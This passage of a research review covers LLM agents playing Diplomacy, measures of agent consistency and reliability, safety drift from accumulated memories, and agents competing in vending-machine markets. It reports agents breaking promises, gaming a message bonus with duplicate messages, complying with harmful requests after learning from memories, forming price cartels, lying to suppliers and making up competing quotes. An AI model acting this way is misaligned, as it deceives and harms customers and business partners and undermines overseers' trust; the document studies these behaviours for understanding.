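To find out what each part contributes, they added the parts one at a time and had three copies of the agent play against four copies of Cicero. The table gives the average result per country.

| Version of the agent | Games won | Games in which it lost all its centres or another country won |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| + modelling the other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
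| + sub-goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| + negotiation steps | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| + reflection with memory | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| + self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

A win rate of 6.7% is better than it looks, because seven countries compete for each win and more than half of the games between Richelieu and Cicero had no outright winner. Sub-goals made the largest difference, which fits the earlier evidence that models tend to choose moves by their immediate results. Modelling the other players added only 0.3 points to the win rate, but it was added first, when the agent had no sub-goals or negotiation steps that could use the information. Guan and colleagues tested only this order, and removing opponent modelling from the finished agent might have lowered the win rate by much more than 0.3 points.

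Richelieu has a small lead over Cicero. It won 6.83% of games to Cicero's 6.03% when it controlled four countries, and 6.70% to 6.10% when it controlled three. If each comparison consisted of 1,000 games, the usual number in the study, two equally good agents would differ this much about one time in ten. The lead is more convincing if draws in which an agent held the most centres also count: 15.5% to 12.9% with four countries, and 15.0% to 13.1% with three.

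The agent correctly inferred other players' intentions about 75% of the time and their relationships about 86% of the time. Guan and colleagues measured this in games where all seven players were Richelieu agents, four running on GPT-4 and three on Llama 3, because other agents don't state their intentions, which leaves nothing to check the inferences against. Agents that share a design probably form similar sub-goals, so each other's intentions should be easier for them to infer than Cicero's or a person's. GPT-4 and Llama 3 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-4 won more games, so its advantage must come largely from something other than the accuracy of these inferences.

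### Playing without special training

Duffy and colleagues built a scaffold that lets ordinary models play full games of Diplomacy without being trained on it. The scaffold describes the board in text, lists the legal orders, and keeps a private diary and a rating of every other player from enemy to ally. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games, while the 24-billion-parameter Devstral-Small controlled the other six countries. The score combined survival, centres held and a bonus for winning early. Larger models generally did better. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, and the small Gemma 3 12B scored lowest, at 29.4.

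Talking to the other players may have held o3 back. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation, but with negotiation its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. The other players had a better opinion of o3 than of Kimi-K2, even when o3 had a large army, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that these good relations made it reluctant to take its allies' territory.

Many models played too passively. With the basic prompt, 58.9% of the orders from Mistral-Small, another small model, were to hold. Three successive rewrites of the prompt cut this to 45.8%, 40.8% and then 24.1%. The last version included the line "your units are conquistadors, not castle guards". Devstral-Small, playing France, won three of ten games with the original prompt and nine of ten with the final one. An improvement this large is unlikely to be luck, even with so few games. The final prompt also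 required the model to name the centres it would capture and gave more examples of support orders, so its aggressive tone may not explain the whole gain.

Duffy and colleagues also removed the record of past orders from the prompt in which the model chose its next ones. They had noticed that models were influenced by their earlier orders, and in replays of a single turn, a larger share of Devstral-Small's orders succeeded when the record was left out. The influence of earlier orders resembles the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues found, in which agents copied stored answers. Richelieu, by contrast, retrieves past turns together with a rating of how they went. However, Duffy and colleagues measured how often orders succeeded rather than how often the model won, and an order can succeed without being useful.

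The researchers also tested persuasion in a game where all the other countries regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of messages to improve relations, using an assigned method. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, though lies succeeded only 11% of the time. Mistral-Small controlled all the other countries, so other models may respond differently.

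### Broken promises

The same study tracked the promises that four models made while playing France in eight games each. GPT-4o identified the promises, and a second copy of GPT-4o checked them against the next set of orders. On average, the models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. The next table gives the percentage broken for each kind of promise.

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 |
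|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10.4 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Defence, such as a non-aggression pact | 18.9 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 49.3 |
| To join an attack | 59.8 | 78.1 | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| To support a unit | 65.8 | 76.0 | 74.4 | 71.8 |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that models are starting to weigh how much a promise would limit them strategically, and to break the most limiting ones. A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that promises of support are harder to carry out. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, whereas support requires a correct order for a particular unit. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders were especially prone to errors. A model that tried to give support but wrote an invalid order would count as having broken its promise. Invalid orders alone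 probably can't explain why two thirds or more of the support promises failed, but a model may also have lost track of a promise or changed its plan.

The judging was also imprecise. Three runs of GPT-4o with different temperatures agreed on 84% of 50 messages, which gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. This statistic corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p_o = 0.84$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, $p_e$ is 0.68, so the judges' agreement was only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The judges were also copies of one model, so they could share its mistakes. Given these limits and only eight games per model, the figures show that these agents' stated commitments are a poor guide to their next moves, but not how often the agents intended to deceive. Comparing the promises with the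 agents' private diaries would be a better test of intent.

Models may differ a good deal in this respect. The scaffold's creator wrote in a launch article for Every that o3 schemed and manipulated other models, while Claude often preferred peace to victory. In a 2026 experiment with a variant of the game, described below, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent kept 96% to 100% of its promises of peace, but it controlled the smallest and weakest country, which had little to gain from attacking.

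### How people and models negotiate

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a small model to label messages from about 4,000 online games between people for eight tactics, including discussing moves, sharing information, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more centres that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in centres gained. The correlation doesn't show that the messages caused the gains, because a player in a strong position has more moves to discuss and more people who want to talk. Eventual winners used the tactics more often than losers who held the same number of centres, which partly answers this objection.

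The team then gave three small models 1,000 situations from these games and had each write the next message. The models' mix of tactics differed from people's. A version of Llama 3 trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning differed most, especially in how often it discussed moves and shared information. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining centres brought all three models closer to the human pattern, but Li and colleagues did not test whether this helped them win. Each model wrote only one message per situation, so the experiment can't show whether a model builds trust over several turns and then uses it.

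### Training the model on the game

Richelieu keeps its experience in memory, but developers can also put it into the model's weights. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, did this for the version without negotiation. A unit has around 26 possible orders, so a player with ten units can choose among about $26^{10}$, or 140 trillion, combinations. DipLLM chooses one order at a time and takes the earlier ones into account:

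$$\pi(a^1,\ldots,a^D \mid s) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \pi(a^d \mid s, a^1,\ldots,a^{d-1}).$$

Here $s$ is the position and $a^d$ is the order for unit $d$ of $D$. For training data, Xu and colleagues had DipNet, an older agent that had learned from human games, play new ones. A search program estimated the value $Q$ of different sets of orders, and they trained the language model towards the policy

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \tau(a \mid s)^{\beta}\, e^{Q(s,a)},$$

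where $a$ is a full set of orders and $\tau$ is the probability that DipNet would choose it. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to human-like play, and a smaller one gives more weight to the expected result.

Against six copies of DipNet, the model won no games when it wrote all its orders at once, with or without training. Choosing orders one at a time raised the untrained model's win rate to 6.7%, and adding training raised it to 25.2%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from handling so many units at once. In games among several kinds of agent, DipLLM won 22.3% and Cicero, with its search switched off, won 20.5%. DipLLM used about 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, though Xu and colleagues estimated Cicero's total from the computing power it used.

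They also built a prompted agent with Richelieu's techniques, and it did poorly, although Guan and colleagues had reported that Richelieu beat Cicero and five other agents without negotiation. The copy may have used a weaker model or lacked the memory that Richelieu built through self-play. It is hard to say how much of Richelieu's success comes from its design until someone runs both versions under the same conditions.

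Training on the full game can produce unintended habits. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed two training runs of Qwen3-235B. One improved steadily and the other stalled, apparently because the model never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. The reward was 1 point for each centre gained, plus 0.02 for each message sent while players were planning moves. In the successful run, the model began to send duplicate messages, which earned the small bonus, and to write duplicate diary entries, even though the entries earned nothing.

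The researchers also looked for behaviours that changed during training, such as building coalitions and exchanging favours, and described ten of them in the prompt of an untrained model. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report this increase as statistically significant, but their calculation fits 20 games per condition, and the result is borderline with the ten games they describe.

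### Memory over many games

In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chan (2026) had seven Claude Opus 4.6 agents play a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China. After each game, every agent wrote lessons for itself, and it could read up to eight of them before giving orders. Chan changed the prompt of only one agent, which played the small state of Han. Before each turn, Han received a general request to reflect, a passage from the I Ching (a Chinese book of divination), a set of tarot cards, or an I Ching passage with the English commentary scrambled.

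Han won none of these 41 games, but the most frequent winner varied with the prompt. Yan won 7 of 11 games with the general request, Qin won 5 of 10 with tarot, and Qi won 5 of 10 with the scrambled text. With the intact I Ching text, Yan and Chu won four games each. Chan calculates that such differences would arise by chance about once in a thousand times if the prompt had no effect. But the games in each condition formed a single series with shared memories, so the experiment compares four series rather than 41 independent games. A chance event early in one series could have shaped the lessons for all its later games.

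Chan also gave the Han agent 40 positions without any memories, and neither the I Ching nor the tarot cards reliably changed how often it held its position. Memory had a clearer effect. Chu invaded Qin through a particular mountain route more often as the agents played more games, and the type of prompt did not predict these invasions. In the first ten games, Chu invaded this way four times in the I Ching condition and five times with the general request. Running several series with the same prompt would show how much the winners vary without any change to Han.

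## Why one agent's behaviour becomes harder to predict

Someone watching an agent play Diplomacy might try to predict whether it will win, which orders it will write next, or how it will play after storing twenty more games in its memory. Improving the agent can make one of these predictions easier and another harder. For instance, a better planner should win more often, but its next orders may be harder to guess.

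### Predicting the result without the moves

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict its every move could play equally well by making those moves. Its programmers therefore couldn't know its moves in advance, but they did know that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this ability to predict the goal but not the moves after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about a human with superhuman intelligence. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as a chess program improves, observers become surer of the final result and less sure of the next move.

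A move can be hard to predict without being random. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move the chess program Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. On each turn the observer is equally unsure what either program will do, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the observer has probably missed a reason for it, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

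In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he knows they will end up at the airport.

The same can happen when an agent buys cola to stock a machine. Suppose each supplier independently fails to deliver one week in ten. An agent that always orders from the same supplier is easy to predict, and its machine is stocked 90% of the time. If the agent instead notices a failed delivery in time and reorders from another supplier, the machine is stocked 99% of the time. An observer can then be more confident that the machine will be stocked, but has to guess which supplier will get the second order.

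This reasoning works only if the observer knows the agent's goal and the agent is good enough to reach it. Many LLM agents fail too often to meet the second condition, as the wide spread of results in *Vending-Bench* showed. Business also differs from chess, where every legal move is acceptable. A shop's owner may correctly predict that the agent will build up a large bank balance, but not that it will do so by ignoring customers who are owed refunds. Reading the agent's reasoning could reveal such a plan, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do.

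### How two runs come apart

Random sampling can make an agent act differently when it repeats a task. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but the agent's behaviour often still varies. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the total, and the order may depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens have almost the same score, the rounding can decide which one the model picks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero wherever the models allowed it, and the agents still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others.

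The chance that two runs diverge grows over a long task, just as the chance of an error does. If two runs have a 2% chance of taking different actions at each step, they have only about a 13% chance of still being identical after 100 steps. They can diverge without either making an error, and both may still reach the same result. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to use a similar mix of actions from run to run but in a different order. The order can matter. An agent that issues a refund before checking the customer's identity takes the same actions as one that checks first, but it may refund the wrong person.

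Planning makes an agent's actions depend on more details of its situation. In the earlier cola example, the cheap offer was worth accepting only if the probability that the supplier was honest was above 0.8. An agent that estimates 0.79 stays with its regular supplier, but if it estimates 0.81, it sends the whole order to the new supplier. A friendly phrase in an email could make that difference. An agent that never considered other suppliers would be unaffected by the email and easier to predict, but it would miss every good offer from them.

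Some details affect an agent although they shouldn't, such as the exact wording of an instruction. The rewritten prompt that helped Devstral-Small win more games of Diplomacy contained new advice, but many models' success rates fell when Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. The agents coped much better when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data. The newest models were generally somewhat less sensitive to wording.

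With memory, more details can change an agent's decision. In the retrieval example, the agent read about a fraud or missed it depending on whether a model had rated it 8 or 9 out of 10. To predict the agent's order, an observer would have to know what is in the memory and which part the scaffold will retrieve.

### Succeeding every time

Benchmarks usually report how often a model succeeds on a single try. A company that uses an agent every day also needs to know how often it succeeds repeatedly. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probabilities of succeeding on all of $k$ tries and on at least one of them are

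$$\text{pass\^{}}k = p^k, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p = 0.9$ on each independent attempt, it has only a 43% chance of succeeding on all $k = 8$ attempts, although it is almost certain to succeed at least once.

However, the tries may not be independent. Suppose an agent always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on a tenth. Its average is also 90%, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks. After one try at each task, an observer can predict the result of every later try. So two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in how predictable they are.

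*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

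The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strictest score. The table gives percentages for five of the 18 models.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
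| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1 | 91.9 | 81.7 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but more than 29 points behind on the strictest score. Both models still do better on that score than they would if their errors were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra has a 97.8% chance of being right on each try, so with independent errors it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It does better because its errors fall mostly on the same few questions, which it gets wrong on every try. Averaged over all 18 models, questions that a model always gets wrong account for about half of the shortfall on the strictest score, and questions that it sometimes gets right account for the rest.

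The stronger models in the table also perform more consistently. The gap between the rates of succeeding at least once in four tries and succeeding on all four is 0.4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But consistent failures can be predicted only by testing the exact question, because a model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same variant and few on the rest.

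Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates are higher than for easy questions in general. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and those errors are weak evidence about an agent that works mainly with text. People answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the team had dropped every question that fewer than three in four people could solve.

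### Consistency in agents that use tools

Rabanser and colleagues ran a similar test on agents, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service cases from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful attempts at task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, the agent's outcome consistency is

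$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2.$$

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails. It adds 0.36 if the agent succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five.

Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. Another possible explanation is that the formula scores a weak model as perfectly consistent if it fails a task every time. As models improve, they may go from always failing a task to sometimes succeeding and then to always succeeding, so their consistency would fall and then recover.

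The overall reliability score combined consistency, resistance to disturbances, and how well agents predicted their own success. Across models released over 24 months, it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules in the customer-service cases, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, though, their confidence became no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which tasks to check.

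These results come from one scaffold per benchmark, and the 26 airline cases are a small sample. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate the current generation.

### Steady and scattered errors

Statisticians split error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which comes from differences between one try and the next. Suppose a vending machine will sell 100 cans next week. One agent always forecasts 80, and another forecasts 80 half the time and 120 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 400, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The owner can correct the first agent's forecast by adding 20, but can't correct any single forecast from the second.

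Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to ask whether capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. For a set of questions $i$, they calculated

$$\text{error}_i = \text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

Error-incoherence is 0 for the first agent in the example and 1 for the second. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models multiple-choice questions, software repair tasks and safety questions, usually repeating each one at least 30 times. For the software tasks, they compared which unit tests the agent's code passed on each attempt.

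Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to require more reasoning, but the pattern also held among attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with almost the same accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked one question about being disconnected.

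By contrast, setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This fits *Humanity's First Exam*, where raising Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to maximum effort increased its strictest score from 35% to 68%. Allowing more reasoning may therefore make answers more repeatable, even though an unusually long attempt at a given question is a warning sign.

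The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on task difficulty. Hägele and colleagues sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though this rise was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

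Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, while a larger one has 0.05 and 0.10. Error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, although the larger model has half the variance. For predicting an agent, the amount of variance usually matters more than its share of the error.

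In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM makes the related objection that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias is highly "incoherent" by the paper's definition, although it almost never goes wrong. He also argues that error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments, and that the experiments can't support conclusions about superhuman AI. Someone replying on the paper's behalf agreed that the original term, "incoherence", had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. A later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

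*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model answered them. This is a good objection to the claim that reasoning causes the variance. An observer can still use the correlation between length and variance to treat an unusually long attempt as less likely to be repeated.

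Variance is also easier to reduce than bias when an agent can try several times. Averaging o4-mini's answers over groups of $E$ attempts reduced the variance in proportion to $1/E$ but left the bias unchanged. An agent can't use this method for actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

### Forecasting success

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so in the limit, capability brings reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but note that current agents are far from that limit and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks. The argument is stronger for a user with a fixed set of tasks. If a new model consistently completes tasks that its predecessor completed half the time, those tasks have become more predictable, whatever happens on harder ones.

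It is also possible to forecast which tasks an agent will complete. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, gives the agent an ability $\theta$ and the task a difficulty $b$, and in its simplest form estimates the probability of success as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

An agent whose ability $\theta$ equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If $\theta$ exceeds the difficulty by 2, the agent succeeds 88% of the time. The standard method of estimating ability and difficulty needs results for every agent and task. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried, 2026) avoids this for coding tasks by estimating difficulty from features such as the problem description and the tests, and ability from the agent's model and scaffold. Developers can then forecast whether an agent will succeed at a task before any agent has tried it.

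Such forecasts work fairly well in software. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) used features of the task, the code and the prompt to predict success. Its AUC was 0.863, meaning that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure 86.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The features explained 41% of the variation in success rates between tasks, but some of them came from the correct solution, which is not available when a real task begins. On 17.7% of the tasks, some repeated runs succeeded and others failed, and a fixed description of the task cannot predict which runs will fail.

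Watching an agent work should help predict whether it will fail, but perhaps by less than it seems. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor using only information available before the run reached an AUC of 0.841 on a standard set of software repairs. That is within the range reported for systems that rely heavily on observing the agent, so some of those systems may be detecting hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. This affects what a developer should do, because starting again can help when a run failed by chance but not when the agent can't do the task.

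Even large collections of results can include few repeated attempts. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) covers 5,230 tasks and 497 combinations of model and scaffold, but with an average of only 1.2 attempts per combination and task. Data like these can show which tasks are hard, but they rarely show whether the same agent would succeed again at the same task.

All of these forecasts are about the result, so an agent can produce the predicted result in a way its owner would never have approved. They also describe the agent as it was when researchers collected the data, which is a problem if its memory keeps growing.

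### Behaviour that drifts after testing

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how agents' safety changes as they learn from experience. In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of ordinary software repairs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without these strategies in its prompt. They also tried adding an instruction telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently.

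| Agent's memory | Requests refused | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Strategies from software repairs | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| The same strategies, with the instruction | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The model's weights were the same throughout, so a safety test of the model alone would have missed the change in behaviour. The instruction undid only part of the damage.

In a second experiment, the team wrote 40 sets of memories of past interactions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, copied actions that had earned good feedback even though doing so went against the interests of the user or the business. They never did this without the memories. In one case, past patients had responded well to reassurance and breathing exercises,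 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. The researchers wrote the memories to test for such shortcuts, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often agents take them in ordinary use.

They also followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations, testing it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until the 60th conversation, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, between the 50th and 60th conversations it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. This is a plausible cause of the collapse. The size of the drop is uncertain because each test used only ten requests. By contrast, safety declined gradually when they trained models on data the models had generated themselves.

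*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) later found a similar loss of safety, but with a different pattern over time. It tested agents in a simulated household after every 20 steps of learning. Although the agents' memories came only from harmless tasks, harmful requests began to succeed much more often early on, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In longer runs, safety was still declining after 800 steps. Safety researchers now test for this kind of drift directly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares models with and without memories of apparently successful behaviour. *MemEvoBench* (2026) puts an agent's answers back into its memory over three rounds to see whether flawed answers lead to worse ones in the next round.

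Safety fell in each of these experiments, so the direction of the drift may be fairly predictable. Its timing is much harder to predict, because a single generous refund can be enough to start it. A developer can avoid the problem by freezing the memory after testing, but the agent then stops learning from its work. Testing again at regular intervals preserves the learning and would catch a change like the one at round 60, though the agent might deal with several customers between the change and the next test.

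## Why groups of agents become harder to predict

Testing an agent regularly helps only if the tests resemble the setting where it works, which may include other agents. The supplier who offers cola at 90 cents may itself be an agent that plans and keeps notes on past customers. If it bargains differently after each order, the purchasing agent will face situations that no earlier test covered.

With $n$ agents, what agent $i$ observes next depends on everyone's actions as well as on the state $s_t$:

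$$o^{\,i}_{t+1} = f_i(s_t, a^1_t, \ldots, a^n_t).$$

A test of one agent replaces the other agents' actions with something fixed, such as the replies of a simple program. In a real group, the other agents choose their actions partly based on what the tested agent did before and what they expect it to do next. Testing whole groups only partly solves this, because ten models can form 220 groups of three if a model may appear more than once, and any group's behavior may change as its members' memories grow.

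### Two vending machines side by side

Suppose agents A and B sell cola from neighbouring machines. Each can costs them 1 dollar, and 100 customers a week buy from whichever machine is cheaper, splitting evenly if the prices are equal. Every week, each agent sets its price at either 2 dollars or 1.80 without seeing the other's choice. The table gives their weekly profits in dollars, with A's first.

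| | B charges 2 dollars | B charges 1.80 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 2 dollars | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| A charges 1.80 | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if neither agent remembers earlier weeks, an observer can predict that both will undercut.

Now suppose that both agents have agreed to charge 2 dollars, and that each will remember a breach for $k$ weeks and charge 1.80 during that time. Breaking the truce earns an extra 30 dollars in the first week and then costs 10 dollars a week for $k$ weeks. But an agent that keeps the truce may find that the other has broken it. Let $q$ be the probability that the other agent keeps it this week. The expected profits over $k+1$ weeks are

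$$\text{keep: } 50(k+1)q + 40k(1-q), \qquad \text{break: } (80+40k)q + 40(k+1)(1-q),$$

so keeping the truce is better when

$$q > \frac{4}{k+1}.$$

If $k$ is 3 or less, no probability is high enough, and both agents undercut as before. If $k$ is 4, an agent should keep the truce when it is more than 80% sure that the other will, and if $k$ is 7, when it is more than 50% sure. The same agents can then either both keep the truce or both undercut, depending on what each expects the other to do. With $k = 4$, a vaguely worded email that lowers $q$ from 0.85 to 0.75 is enough to start a price war.

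Longer memories therefore make a truce possible but also make the result harder to predict, because it depends on what each agent believes about the other. Testing agent A against a program that always charges 2 dollars would not help predict how A would treat a partner that remembers, because A would learn that the program never retaliates and would undercut it every week.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The agents couldn't communicate, but each could read the past prices and the notes it had written about its own plans. Although they were told only to seek long-run profit, their prices settled above the competitive level, partly because they were concerned about starting a price war. Small changes to harmless-looking phrases in the prompt substantially affected how high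 the prices went. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the researchers designed the market, so they knew the competitive price and could measure how far the agents departed from it.

### Truces in Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena has a richer setting but lacks this control. It is a version of *Vending-Bench 2* in which several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each agent separately.

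In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 played six games. Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to the trade publication Vending Times (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi one. Without the number of truces each agent joined, these totals can't be converted into rates. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar schemes, such as dividing up the products or setting price floors.

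An agent's results when playing alone did not reliably predict its results in the arena with other agents. In solo games, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and Sol $9,619, but the runs varied enough that this lead could be chance. (Some press reports mistakenly give Opus 5's solo average as an arena result.) Sol won in the arena, even though it paid customers $655 in refunds and Opus 5 paid only $8.54.

Results were more regular in the next set of games, reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol earned the most both alone and in the arena. All three models earned less when they had to compete. GPT-6 Sol's average fell by 27%, Grok 4.7's by 25% and Claude Opus 5.5's by 12%, and this smaller drop put Opus 5.5 slightly ahead of Grok. A solo test can thus identify a much stronger player, but it is little help in predicting whether the players will form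 a cartel.

### From one version to the next

Andon Labs' reports on Claude models give little reason to expect that a new version of a model will behave well because the previous one did. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.6 and 4.7 formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then described a partial return to the earlier behaviour.

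| Model | Reported in 2026 | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Joined cartels, but less often than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Started every cartel in five arena games |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part in four arena games |

Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one email it gave a new supplier a list of prices it claimed to have paid before, but it had multiplied the real prices by about 0.79. The GPT models changed in the other direction. Andon Labs had found no lies by GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Sol told a supplier about a competing quote it had made up. So a model can improve in one respect while getting worse in another, or while a related model gets worse.

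The other players also affected these results. When Fable 5 played with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 proposed all the cartels, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never accepted any. Opus 4.8 would presumably have looked more honest in a group where nobody invited it to join a cartel. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, but volume can't fully explain the difference, because the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high.

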